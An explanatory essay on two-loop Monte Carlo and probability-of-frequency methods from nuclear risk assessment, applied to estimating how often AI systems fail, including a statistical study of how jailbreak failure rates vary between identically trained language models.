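# Two-loop Monte Carlo and probability-of-frequency models for AI failure rates

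## Frequencies, probabilities and the two nested loops

A two-loop Monte Carlo model is a computer simulation that estimates both how often a system fails and how uncertain that estimate is. Monte Carlo methods estimate how likely an outcome is by simulating a situation thousands of times with random draws and counting how often the outcome occurs. With two loops, the program first draws one possible version of the facts that the analyst does not know, simulates many random events under that version, and then repeats the process with another version. Nuclear engineers use the method in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which identifies the ways a plant could have an accident and estimates their frequencies and consequences. Developers can use the same structure to estimate how often an AI system will fail in use.

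Such a model outputs a probability distribution over a frequency. The rest of the method makes little sense until the reader distinguishes probability from frequency, which can sound like the same idea.

### Frequency and probability

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) separated frequency from probability for risk analysts. For about two hundred years, one school had treated probability as a fact about repeated experiments and another had treated it as a state of mind. Kaplan and Garrick thought both schools were right, but were using the same word for different things. They used "frequency" for the result of an experiment with repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. A frequency is a measurable number even if the experiment lies in the future or nobody will ever run it.

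A degree of belief needs a scale, and frequency can provide one. Suppose a person draws a coupon blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. "Probability 0.632" means the degree of confidence the person has that the coupon will be number 632 or lower. The person can then use 0.632 to express the same confidence about a one-time event, such as tomorrow's horse race.

Their main example is a coin. Someone can ask for the probability of heads on the next toss, and the answer is a single number. Or someone can announce 10,000 tosses and ask what share of them will come up heads. Nobody knows that share in advance, so an honest answer is a curve p(φ) that spreads probability over the possible shares φ. The mean of the curve answers the question about the next toss:

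P(heads on the next toss) = ∫₀¹ φ p(φ) dφ

A single probability does not determine the curve it was calculated from. Suppose Anna has examined a coin and is sure that it is fair, while Ben knows only that his coin came from a box in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Both assign a probability of 0.5 to heads on the next toss, but for ten heads in a row Anna's probability is 1 in 1,024 and Ben's is 1 in 2.

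The general formula appears in staff training at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors. In the NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture on the subject, the probability of k heads in n tosses is

P(k heads in n tosses) = ∫₀¹ C(n,k) φᵏ (1−φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(φ) dφ

where C(n,k) counts the orders in which k heads can fall among n tosses. Everything before p(φ) is the ordinary binomial formula, which covers the luck of the tosses once φ is known. The curve p(φ) then weights each φ by how strongly the analyst believes in it.

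The failure frequency φ is the share of uses in which a given system fails, over very many uses drawn from a stated pattern of use. The curve over φ is the probability of frequency, and averaging over it gives a predictive probability, such as the chance that the next use fails. The predictive probability is enough for an operator who cares about a single use. Someone who plans a million uses of one system is closer to Ben's position, because the system may fail many times or hardly at all.

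### From one risk curve to a family of curves

Kaplan and Garrick drew the distinction in order to define risk. In their account, a risk analysis is a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and an amount of damage. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the likelihoods from the worst one downwards gives a risk curve, whose height at damage x is the likelihood of damage x or worse.

They observed that anyone who presents such a curve is soon asked how confident he is in it. If the heights are probabilities, he is being asked how confident he is in his own confidence, and that question has no clear answer. They therefore made the heights frequencies. If the plant could be run a great many times, recording how often each scenario occurred would yield one definite curve. Since nobody has run that experiment, the analyst does not know which curve it would yield, and spreads probability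 over a family of possible curves.

To use the family, the analyst picks a damage level and reads the height of the curve labelled 0.90 at that level. The analyst is 90% confident that damage of that size or worse occurs no more often than that. Averaging the family at each damage level gives back the single curve that the analyst started with, so the family keeps all the information in that curve. In the simplest case, for AI systems as well, there is only one kind of failure and nobody grades its severity, so the family reduces to one distribution over φ.

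They held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same family of curves, and that the result is in that sense objective. This claim deserves some caution because its condition is strong. The NRC's *Evidence and Estimation*, another lecture in the same course, treats the state of knowledge behind a probability as dependent on the assessor, which is probably the more useful assumption when two teams disagree. A probability-of-frequency curve depends on both the analyst and the evidence used, so readers need to know both.

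### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

The two loops correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that arises anew in each event the model covers. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about something that is the same for all of those events. The NRC illustrates both with a safety relief valve. Uncertainty about how many times the valve will operate before it fails is aleatory, and no amount of study can remove that randomness. Uncertainty about the valve's true failure rate is epistemic, because more testing would reduce it.

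If probability is strictly a degree of belief, all uncertainty is epistemic, as the NRC acknowledges. It keeps the aleatory part as a modelling device that incorporates the analyst's understanding of the process and leaves parameters that people can discuss and estimate. Analysts dispute where the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty falls in particular cases, and they have also had trouble with the terminology. Twelve years after the joint paper, Kaplan (1993), in *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties*, was still trying to bring consistency to "probability", "frequency", "variability" and "randomness", and the NRC concedes in its lecture that terminology remains "a source of angst".

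Epistemic uncertainty includes uncertainty about parameter values and, according to the NRC's lecture, about whether the model has the right form and whether the list of scenarios is complete. Nuclear practice handles the last two less thoroughly. The lecture says that analysts must currently characterise model uncertainty but need not quantify it. They usually rely on models that the profession has agreed on and on sensitivity studies, which change an assumption to see how the answer changes. For completeness, Kaplan and Garrick proposed a catch-all category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, using the fact that none has yet occurred as evidence about the category's frequency. A curve that reflects only parameter uncertainty is likely to understate the analyst's uncertainty.

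### The two-loop algorithm

Write θ for everything that is fixed but unknown, and p(θ) for the analyst's distribution over it. Each θ implies some failure frequency φ(θ). The algorithm makes m passes through the outer loop and simulates n events in each pass:

```
for j = 1 to m:                          # outer loop: epistemic
    draw θ_j from p(θ)
    failures = 0
    for i = 1 to n:                      # inner loop: aleatory
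        simulate one random event, with θ_j held fixed
        if the event is a failure:
            failures = failures + 1
    f_j = failures / n                   # estimates φ(θ_j)
report the distribution of f_1, f_2, ..., f_m
```

Dakota, software from Sandia National Laboratories for this kind of analysis, works the same way. It runs a separate inner analysis for each set of epistemic values and returns an ensemble of results, one per set. Its documentation calls this "second-order probability" when the outer quantities have probability distributions.

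The most important step is to hold θ fixed while the inner loop runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a system fails in 0.1% of uses and a 10% chance that it fails in 10% of uses. The two-loop program returns a failure share near 0.1% on about nine passes in ten and near 10% on the rest. If the program mistakenly draws a new θ for every event, it returns a share close to 1.09% on every pass. That figure is the correct predictive probability for a single use, but it is wrong as a description of the system, because the analyst is certain that the system's failure rate is either 0.1% or 10%.

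When n is finite, each f_j also includes some random sampling error, so the reported distribution is somewhat wider than the true distribution of φ.

### When a formula replaces the inner loop

Most nuclear studies replace the inner loop with a calculation based on a fault tree, a diagram of AND and OR gates that links the failures of single components to a failure of the whole system, which analysts call the top event. Suppose that a plant has two backup generators and loses emergency power only if neither one starts. If each fails to start with frequency φ, and the two failures are independent, both fail with frequency φ². A program could estimate that number by simulating millions of paired attempts, but one multiplication gives it exactly.

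Only the outer loop remains. The program draws values for the component failure frequencies, uses the logic to calculate the result for the top event, stores it and repeats. Idaho National Laboratory teaches the procedure in this form in its course on Bayesian estimation for risk assessment. The formula already accounts for aleatory uncertainty, so an ordinary reactor study shows a single layer of sampling, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the analysts considered only one kind of uncertainty.

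Durga Rao, Kushwaha and colleagues (2007), in *Quantification of epistemic and aleatory uncertainties in level-1 probabilistic safety assessment studies*, are more critical. They say analysts usually sample the epistemic variables but neglect aleatory uncertainty, because they use point estimates for times to failure and times to repair. They argue that treating both kinds requires a two-phase simulation, with the epistemic variables in the outer loop and the aleatory variables in the inner loop. This criticism matters when somebody wants the spread of outcomes, such as the hours of downtime one plant might have in a year. It matters less for a long-run frequency, because a correct formula already averages over the random events.

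Sometimes there is no formula because much depends on timing. In a station blackout, when a plant loses its alternating-current power, the outcome can depend on whether the batteries outlast the repair of the generators, how soon operators can bring in another source of water, and how many times a relief valve cycles before it sticks open. Dynamic PRA handles such cases by running a physical simulation of the accident in place of the logic diagram. Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues (2022) did this at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency for a blackout at a boiling water reactor, in *Uncertainty Analysis of Dynamic PRA Using Nested Monte Carlo Simulations*. They explain in their conference slides that the analysis requires a second, nested loop because simulation has replaced the logic model.

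Their inner loop drew repair times, battery life, the number of valve cycles and similar quantities, and passed them to MELCOR, a computer code that models severe reactor accidents. Their outer loop drew the parameters of those quantities' distributions and physical unknowns such as the pressure at which the containment fails early. They ran 6,723 inner simulations and 200 outer ones. The point estimate for the probability of a large early release of radioactive material, given a blackout, was 0.00138, and across the outer loop the estimate ranged from 0.00086 to 0.0036.

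Nesting the loops multiplies their sample counts. A full inner loop for each of 200 outer passes comes to about 1.3 million accident simulations, and the team used machine-learning models to predict some of the results from earlier runs. Their study is good evidence that the method is workable but weaker evidence for the range it produced, because the analysts gave most of the outer parameters uniform distributions and write that validating the result would take a traditional PRA. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used the same arrangement on a smaller problem, running two-loop samples through a physical model of the pressure at which cracked welds fail.

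### How evidence sets the width of the curve

For reactor components, the distributions in the outer loop come largely from counts of failures and trials. The NRC's lecture on uncertainty compares industry records for several kinds of equipment. Emergency diesel generators failed to start 214 times in 75,452 trials (0.28%). Explosive valves, which use a small charge to open a line once, failed 3 times in 713 (0.42%). The rates are not far apart, but the valve estimate is much less certain because it rests on only three failures. When failures are rare, the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, which gives nearly 60% for the valves and about 7% for the generators.

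The NRC's *Component Reliability Data Sheets 2015 Update* (2017) contains the distributions the agency fitted to these records. Its count for the diesel generators is one trial lower. The last column of the table below is the 95th percentile divided by the 5th.

| Component | Failures in trials | Observed share | 5th to 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators | 214 in 75,451 | 0.28% | 0.15% to 0.46% | 3.0 |
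| Explosive valves | 3 in 713 | 0.42% | 0.15% to 0.98% | 6.5 |
| Station blackout generators | 12 in 419 | 2.9% | 1.75% to 4.45% | 2.5 |

The explosive valves have the widest curve, as they should. The diesel generators are more puzzling, because the NRC's interval is several times wider than the one calculated from the raw counts by assuming that every such generator in the country has the same failure frequency. Under that assumption, 214 failures would put the frequency between about 0.25% and 0.32%.

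The NRC fitted the distribution at plant level to diesel data from 95 plants, so the curve's width includes the differences between plants. (Kaplan and Garrick had sketched a two-stage use of Bayes' theorem for the same purpose.) The fitted curve is about as wide as 9 failures in 3,200 trials would give for a single plant with no other history. More than 75,000 trials therefore determine the industry average quite precisely but leave considerable uncertainty about any particular plant. The NRC also warns in its lecture that pooling data raises confidence about the population, though not necessarily about the plant under study.

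The curve for the station blackout generators is based on only 12 failures, yet it is narrower in relative terms than the one for the diesels. The NRC pooled the data from four plants, as it does when the plant-level fit gives no result or an absurdly wide one. Four plants provide little information about how much plants differ. The curve is narrow because pooling leaves those differences out, so its narrowness is not evidence that they are small.

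Evidence also becomes outdated. The NRC's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* explains that the agency's 2020 update analyzed only the most recent 15 years of data, because industry performance had improved and older records no longer described it well.

The width of the curve for φ affects even the average risk. The two backup generators fail together with frequency φ². They are at the same plant and share the same unknown φ, so the program has to use one draw for both. Under the NRC's curve for diesel generators, the average of φ² is about 11% higher than the square of the average φ. With a curve as wide as the one for explosive valves, it is about 28% higher. An analyst who squares the best estimate of φ will therefore understate the risk, and the error grows with the uncertainty about φ.

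For an AI system, the counterparts are the training run, the input and the sampled output. A training run is one complete training of a model, including its random initialisation, data order and hardware effects. It fixes the model's weights, so the outer loop draws it once per pass and every use in that pass involves the same model. The inner loop draws an input from the stated pattern of use and then an output, because a language model usually picks its words at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. The training run corresponds to the plant in the diesel data, and a single use corresponds to one attempt to start a generator. No known formula turns a set of weights into a failure frequency, so the frequency has to be estimated by running the inner loop.

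## Deciding what is drawn once and what is drawn for each event

The reasoning for putting the training run in the outer loop leads to a general rule. The analyst lists the events that the decision covers, then puts whatever they all share in the outer loop and whatever changes from one event to the next in the inner loop.

Engineers often sort uncertainties instead by whether anyone could reduce them. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. On this view, the label depends on the modeller. Chabridon (2020), in lecture slides that cite the paper, describes the classification as more the analyst's decision than a matter of nature.

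The two tests usually give the same result, because people can study a fact that stays fixed. A training run is an exception. Before the run, nobody can tell whether a random initialisation will give a better or worse model than the last one, so the uncertainty looks aleatory. Once the model exists, anyone with access can test it, so the same uncertainty looks epistemic. The sorting rule puts the run in the outer loop both before and after training, because the model's uses depend on the run in the same way at both times.

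Sharing matters because it determines what averages out. If K of n uses fail, then

Var(K/n) = E[φ(1−φ)]/n + Var(φ)

The first term comes from chance variation between individual uses and shrinks as n grows, but the second comes from the shared facts that determine φ and does not depend on n. A program that redraws the shared facts for every event leaves out the second term, which may be nearly all of the uncertainty for a widely used system.

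Structural engineers have the same problem with earthquakes, because some properties of a building are uncertain but stay the same in every earthquake. Beck (2022), in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, explains that including such uncertainties in an annual failure rate violates the usual assumption that failures are independent. Earlier work had found the error negligible for buildings that rarely collapse. It could be significant for less severe damage, or for the chance of failure over a building's whole life.

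If n uses share one failure frequency φ, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − E[(1−φ)ⁿ]. When nφ is small, this probability is close to n·E[φ], whether φ is drawn once or separately for each use. But nφ will seldom be small for popular AI systems, because even a failure frequency of one in a million gives nφ = 1 over a million uses.

### Sorting the parts of an AI system

The table applies the rule to a developer about to release one trained model. The events are all the uses of that model.

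| What is uncertain | Where it goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Outer loop | Every use runs on the same weights |
| Data recipe | Outer loop, together with the run | The weights already reflect it, so it needs no separate draw |
| Pattern of use | Outer loop | The mix of requests is unknown, but one mix applies to all uses |
| Grader error | Outer loop for a consistent bias, inner loop for random slips | A bias affects every test result in the same direction |
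| Input | Inner loop | Each use brings a new one |
| Sampled output | Inner loop | The model picks its words afresh each time |
| System updates | A level between the two | An update affects every use until the next update |

People easily confuse the pattern of use with the input. The pattern is the mix of requests, such as the share that concern medicine, and the input is one request from that mix. A developer who has never released a similar product may be quite unsure of the mix. If an analyst guesses a new mix for each simulated input, this uncertainty averages out in the simulation, but it won't in real use, where the requests all come from the same mix. If the mix is likely to drift during the period, the analyst can redraw it each month, as for an update.

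Grader error is different in kind, because it does not cause failures in use. A grader is the person or program that decides whether a test answer counts as a failure, and its errors distort the evidence about φ. Suppose it catches a share c of real failures and wrongly flags a share w of good answers. The share of test answers that it marks as failures then tends towards

cφ + w(1−φ)

Suppose a grader catches half of all failures and never flags a good answer. If a model fails in 2% of uses, its measured failure rate will be about 1%, and a larger test will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2%. The grader's catch rate, c, and its rate of wrongly flagging good answers, w, therefore belong in the outer loop. The inner loop simulates the chance variation in which answers the grader misjudges.

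System updates include new weights, a changed filter or rewritten standing instructions. If the decision covers only the period up to the next update, the analyst can ignore future updates. If it covers a longer period, two loops are not enough, because some facts will stay fixed for part of the period and then change.

### How the question changes the answer

The NRC's lecture on uncertainty gives a similar example, in which the spread of a crack through a weld depends on local conditions such as the copper content of the metal and the shape of the flaw. The analyst can treat those conditions as aleatory for a randomly chosen location, where they follow a statistical distribution, and as epistemic for a specific location, where somebody could in principle find them out. The right choice depends on which question the model has to answer.

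For AI, the next model a developer will train resembles the random location, and an existing model resembles the specific one. Suppose, using the failure rates from earlier, that a training method usually produces a good model (0.1% of uses fail) but sometimes a bad one (10%). The analyst does not know how often the method produces a bad model, but she thinks 2% of runs and 18% of runs are equally likely, which gives an average of 10% of runs.

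A developer deciding whether to release a finished model cares only about that model. Before any tests, it has a 10% chance of being bad, and the run goes in the outer loop. The developer can also test the model. In this example, a short test is very informative, because a bad model would get through 100 test prompts without a failure only about once in 38,000 attempts. After such a test, it hardly matters whether the method goes wrong in 2% of runs or 18%.

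Someone who approves the training method before the run has no model to test. If the approval covers a single model, all its uses will still share one training run, so the run stays in the outer loop. Each outer pass now draws how often the method produces a bad model, and then whether this run produces one. The chance of a bad model is again 10%. Training and testing other models by the same method could show whether it produces bad models 2% or 18% of the time, but an approver who learned that the rate was 2% would still face a 2% chance that this model is bad.

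What belongs in each loop changes if the approval covers any number of models, perhaps because many developers will use the method. The approver may then want to know what share of training runs will go wrong. For that question, each training run is an event drawn in the inner loop, and the outer loop draws only whether the share is 2% or 18%. The result is still a probability of frequency, but the frequency is a share of runs instead of a share of uses.

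A regulator who oversees a year of twelve releases needs both views at once. Assume that the developer trains a new model from scratch for each release. All uses of the January model share the January run, but uses of the February model do not. The run is therefore neither fixed for the whole year nor new for each use. The data recipe and the method's tendency to go wrong may well stay the same all year. The program needs a middle level that redraws the run at each release:

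```
for j = 1 to m:                          # outer level: fixed all year
    draw the facts about the method and the pattern of use
    for r = 1 to 12:                     # middle level: one release
        draw a training run made by that method
        for i = 1 to n:                  # inner level: one use
            simulate one use of that run's model
        record the failure share of release r
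    record the failure share for the year
```

The table below shows how much the middle level matters in the invented example. It compares three assumptions that all give a 10% chance that any particular release is bad.

| Assumption about the runs | At least one bad release | At least three bad releases |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve releases share one run | 10% | 10% |
| Each release has its own run, and 10% of runs are known to go wrong | 72% | 11% |
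| Each release has its own run, and either 2% or 18% of runs go wrong | 56% | 19% |

A regulator who applied the two-loop model for a single release to the whole year would be using the first row, and would badly underestimate the chance of at least one bad model. The second row corrects that but treats the releases as independent, even though they share a method. If that method is prone to going wrong, it is prone all year. The third row accounts for this, so it gives a higher probability than the second row to both a year with no bad models and a year with many.

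The same structure appears in the variance. Let μ be the average failure frequency of models that the method produces and τ² the variance of φ from run to run. If each release has n uses,

Var(failure share for the year) = Var(μ) + E[τ²]/12 + E[φ(1−φ)]/(12n)

Averaging over twelve releases partly cancels the differences between runs but does not reduce uncertainty about the method. The size of τ² for real models has to be measured.

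Developers do not always train each release from scratch. If all twelve releases come from one base model through further training, they share the base run, which moves to the outer level and is drawn once. Only the later training is redrawn for each release. A regulator needs to know how the releases are related to choose the right version of the two-loop model, so this is one of the first things to ask the developer.

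### A precedent in software reliability

The idea of treating a whole piece of software as a random draw is at least forty years old. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, used it at NASA to study a safety technique in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority. They wanted to know how often most of the programs would fail together.

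In their model, inputs x arrive at random according to a usage distribution Q. A given program either fails on an input, written v(x) = 1, or handles it correctly, written v(x) = 0. The failure probability of that program is

∫ v(x) dQ

which is the failure frequency φ of one particular program. They then imagine a population of programmers who could have written it. If r(x) is the share of that population whose programs fail on input x, the average failure probability over the population is

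∫ r(x) dQ

Eckhardt and Lee compare the difference between these two integrals to the difference between the reliability of one hardware device and that of its type. They observe that people want predictions about a particular device but usually base them on tests of other devices from the same population. An approver who judges a training method by the models it has already produced is in the same position.

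The model can be pictured as a large grid with a row for each possible program and a column for each possible input. Averaging along a row gives the φ of one program, and averaging down a column gives r(x), the difficulty of one input. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to their paper, shows a precise duality between the choice of program and the choice of input, so the mathematics does not determine which belongs in the outer loop. Programs go in the outer loop and inputs in the inner one because, in practice, someone installs one program and then runs it on a great many inputs.

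Reading the grid by columns gives the probability that two independently written programs both fail on the same input. It is ∫ r(x)² dQ, where r(x) is the fraction of programs that fail on input x and Q is the distribution of inputs. This exceeds the square of the average failure probability unless all inputs are equally difficult. There were no data on r(x), so the calculation used an assumed distribution in which no program fails on most inputs and as many as 10% of programs fail on a few. The average program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but under the assumed distribution it took seventeen. If a developer uses one model to check another from the same data recipe, the two will probably also fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

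In this framework, a program always gives the same result on the same input, so v(x) is 0 or 1. For a language model, whose answers can vary, v(x) becomes a probability. The framework also assumes a random sample of programs, and the paper concedes that real experiments will seldom meet this assumption strictly. Developers do not choose their training runs at random either, since they may discard a run that looks bad.

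### What happens when analysts move a variable

If the classification is partly a choice, two competent analysts may choose differently. Some engineers argue that this is harmless as long as the conclusions do not change. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) tested that argument on PNNL's model of cracked welds.

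Their weld joins a pipe to the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure in a reactor's cooling system. The model draws the time at which a crack begins, then calculates the crack's depth after 60 years and the pressure at which the weld would rupture. Its inputs include the residual stress in the weld, the strength of the metal and several constants in the equations for cracking. The analysts defined eight cases. The main inputs were all aleatory in one case and all epistemic in another, although in the second the crack's starting time and position kept a random element. Five more cases mixed the two types. In these seven cases, each input had the same probability distribution whichever loop it was in. The program ran 3,000 inner simulations in each of 3,000 outer passes, which gave nine million rupture pressures per case.

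They then summarised the results in four ways that a decision-maker might use:

- a single pool of all nine million pressures;
- the average pressure in each outer pass, shown as a distribution over the passes;
- a chosen percentile of the pressures in each outer pass, again shown as a distribution;
- a plot of the individual pressures from a few outer passes side by side.

The pooled results hardly changed. Across the first seven cases, the share of simulations in which a crack began within 60 years stayed between 96.17% and 96.26%, and the curves of rupture pressure were almost identical. The theory predicts this, because pooling discards information about which loop a number came from.

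The distribution of averages did change. A cautious engineer might want the level that the average rupture pressure exceeds with 95% probability. It differed by more than 30 MPa between cases, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 MPa. The curves fell into two groups, depending mainly on whether the residual stress was in the inner or outer loop.

Percentiles were no more reliable. About 17% of the simulated pressures were zero because the crack had gone through the wall, and so many zeros made the lowest percentiles hard to compare. The analysts tried a less extreme measure, taking the 25th percentile within each outer pass and then the 25th percentile of those results. It varied less between cases, but still too much for them to call it robust. The plots also changed when the analysts moved inputs between loops.

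Unwin and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps the distinction needs a more consistent and defensible basis for classifying inputs. The size of the effect is specific to their model, and for several inputs they assumed a range of 10% either side of a published value. The general result should still apply to other models, because moving an influential input between loops changes which inputs stay fixed within each inner average.

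The sorting rule gives a basis for assigning quantities to the two loops, but it has to be applied to a specific question, and the weld study did not specify one. If the question is about many welds across an industry, residual stress goes in the inner loop because each weld has its own. A constant that describes how the alloy cracks is presumably the same for all of them, so it goes in the outer loop. If the question is whether one weld will rupture, there is only one event, so nothing is shared between events and the engineer needs only the pooled distribution.

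### Sensitivity bounds and the training run

Jyrkama and Pandey (2015) raise a more basic objection in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*. They accept two loops when the analyst is unsure of the parameters of a probability distribution. But analysts also move some ordinary random variables into the outer loop, even though they treat the distributions of those variables as known. Jyrkama and Pandey argue that the resulting range then does not measure confidence in the failure probability.

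Their example is a pipe that leaks some time after a crack begins. The time to leak is

T_L = T_I + W/R

where T_I is the time until the crack begins, W is the thickness of the wall and R is the speed at which the crack grows. The wall is 40 mm thick. T_I follows a Weibull distribution, a standard choice for times to failure, with shape 3 and scale 480 months. R follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5 mm a month and a standard deviation of 1. A crack therefore takes decades to appear but only about eight months to get through the wall. The average time to leak is 437 months, and the probability of a leak within 60 years is 0.96.

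That 0.96, the probability of a leak by a certain date, is fixed once the distributions are given, even though the time of the leak is uncertain. The only uncertainty in the 0.96 comes from estimating it with a finite number of simulations.

Jyrkama and Pandey then put T_I in the outer loop. Each pass fixes the month when the crack begins, so its curve stays at zero until shortly after that month and then jumps almost straight to one. When they put R in the outer loop instead, the curves nearly coincide. Their distributions imply a leak probability of about 66% at month 500. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile at that month is 0% to 100% with T_I in the outer loop, and about 65% to 66% with R in the outer loop. The average is the same in both cases because averaging over the outer variable always gives the overall probability.

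One failure probability cannot have two such different confidence intervals. Jyrkama and Pandey call the ranges sensitivity bounds because they show how strongly the result depends on whichever variable the analyst moved to the outer loop. Such bounds help analysts decide what to study next, and here they show that the time to initiation matters far more than the growth rate. The problem also arises in practice. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, a short statement of the same argument, warns that xLPR, a project that calculates how reactor piping fails, lets users assign many variables to either loop.

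The objection seems correct for the pipe, and the sorting rule leads to the same conclusion. A single pipe has only one first leak, so T_I and R are each drawn once, and there is no reason to put one in a loop outside the other.

It also appears to apply to AI. If an analyst knows the run-to-run distribution exactly, the probability that a newly trained model fails on its first use is a fixed number, like the 0.96. Putting the training run in the outer loop produces a range around that number, and by Jyrkama and Pandey's argument the ends of that range are sensitivity bounds, conditional on the run.

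These failure frequencies are conditional on the run, which makes them useful for a decision about one shared model. If the pipe example instead had a thousand pipes that all began to crack in the same unknown month, then by month 500 either nearly all of them would have leaked or hardly any would have, and an operator who planned for 660 leaks would almost certainly be wrong. The range from 0% to 100% would then correctly describe the share of pipes that had leaked. Similarly, all users of a released model get the same run, so they experience the failure frequency conditional on that run, whatever the average over other runs would have been.

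The objection still matters for how analysts describe the range. Before training, a 90% range for the next model's failure frequency is wide partly because runs differ and partly because the analyst does not know the run-to-run distribution exactly. Testing more models from the same method reduces the uncertainty about that distribution, but the uncertainty from differences between runs remains until someone can test the new model itself. Presenting the whole range as uncertainty about the method's average failure frequency is the mistake that Jyrkama and Pandey describe.

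## How much failure rates differ between training runs

Measuring the run-to-run variance τ² requires training the same kind of model several times and testing every copy. Few people have done this, mainly because of the cost. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing time, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training is fairly cheap to repeat, so many studies repeat only that stage. Studies that repeat pretraining mostly use small models.

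### Differences in the overall failure rate

The most direct evidence comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). Chang, Kuo and colleagues started with 75 models from DataDecide, a public collection that includes three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. Each model has one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The three runs of a recipe used the same data and settings and differed only in their seed, the number that starts the random number generator. They then made two versions of each model with the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which gave 150 models.

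Every model then answered 3,212 adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests written to get past a model's safety training, 20 times each. A grader model called WildGuard decided which answers were refusals. The failure frequency φ here is the share of answers that were not. Its variance across the 150 models splits into three parts:

| Source of the difference | Share of variance | 95% interval |
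|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the three is uncertain, but the combined effect of the last two is clearer. On the grader's scale, one model's failure rate typically lies 3.44 percentage points from the average for its recipe. That figure is τ for these models, since it covers a complete training run. The recipe averages vary about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. As a result, testing one model from each of two recipes put the recipes in the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons, judged against the average of all six models of each recipe.

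Testing one model from each of three pretraining runs reduces the error to 1.99 points, which is 3.44 divided by √3. Post-training more copies from a single pretraining run helps less. The variance shares imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 points from the pretraining run and 2.1 from the post-training seed, so the error would not fall below about 2.7 points however many copies were tested. An analyst who models a year of releases built on one base model needs the two figures separately.

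Errors by the grader, WildGuard, make all these figures less certain than they look. Two of the authors labelled about 400 answers by hand. WildGuard had caught 98% of the real failures in this sample but had also flagged about 37% of the answers that were not failures. It put the average failure rate of the 150 models at 52.8%, but the hand labels suggest 27.8%.

The effect of the grader's false alarms on τ depends on how they arise. Chang and colleagues multiply each rate by the share of flagged answers that the hand labels confirmed, about half, which would cut τ from 3.44 points to about 1.8. But if the grader wrongly flags a constant share w of good answers, as the formula cφ + w(1−φ) assumes, then measured differences between models are only c − w, or about 0.61, times the real ones, and τ would be about 5.6 points. There are too few hand labels to show whether the grader errs equally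 on every model, so it is unclear which correction is more accurate.

The variance shares also depend on the grader. With a second grader model, Qwen3Guard, the pretraining run accounts for 49% of the variance and the data recipe for only 23%.

The shares of variance also depend on the kind of failure. When the failure is refusing a harmless request, the pretraining run accounts for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues gave each of its three pretraining runs four post-training seeds. Averaged over those seeds, the three runs failed on 48.4%, 48.8% and 49.4% of the adversarial prompts, but refused 39.5%, 28.2% and 32.2% of the harmless ones. A value of τ measured for one kind of failure would therefore be badly wrong for the other.

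### Differences in which inputs fail

Two models can fail equally often but on different inputs. To check for this, Chang and colleagues took each model's failure rate on every prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models have the same pattern of high and low failure rates across prompts.

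The table gives the average correlation and two related measures. One is how often a prompt that makes the first model fail at least 90% of the time does the same to the second. The other, in the last column, is how often a type of attack that beats another by 10 to 20 points on the first model does worse than it on the second.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable failures that recur | Attack order reversed |
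|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Nearly all of the change in which prompts a model fails on comes with a new pretraining run, and changing the data recipe as well adds little. Under the main grader, then, the recipe strongly affects how often a model fails but only slightly affects which prompts it fails on. The pattern of failures is so distinctive that, given one model's failures, Chang and colleagues could pick out the other model from the same pretraining run among 75 candidates every time. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, they could do so 98% of the time.

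A grader that repeats its mistakes on similar answers could exaggerate this result, so 1,200 answers from four models were also labelled by hand. Under the hand labels, without the noise correction, models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479. This gap is smaller than the one the grader's labels give for the same answers.

Something similar happens before any safety training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly steady across seeds, but the models agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

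Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers in accuracy and had sudden spikes in the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce. A developer watching the loss would probably have noticed the spikes and might have restarted training. But the loss seems to be a poor guide to refusals. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run, the new models had almost the same loss on held-out text as the old ones but failed on different prompts.

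These patterns matter for the outer loop because two training runs with the same φ on today's mix of requests may fail at quite different rates after the mix changes.

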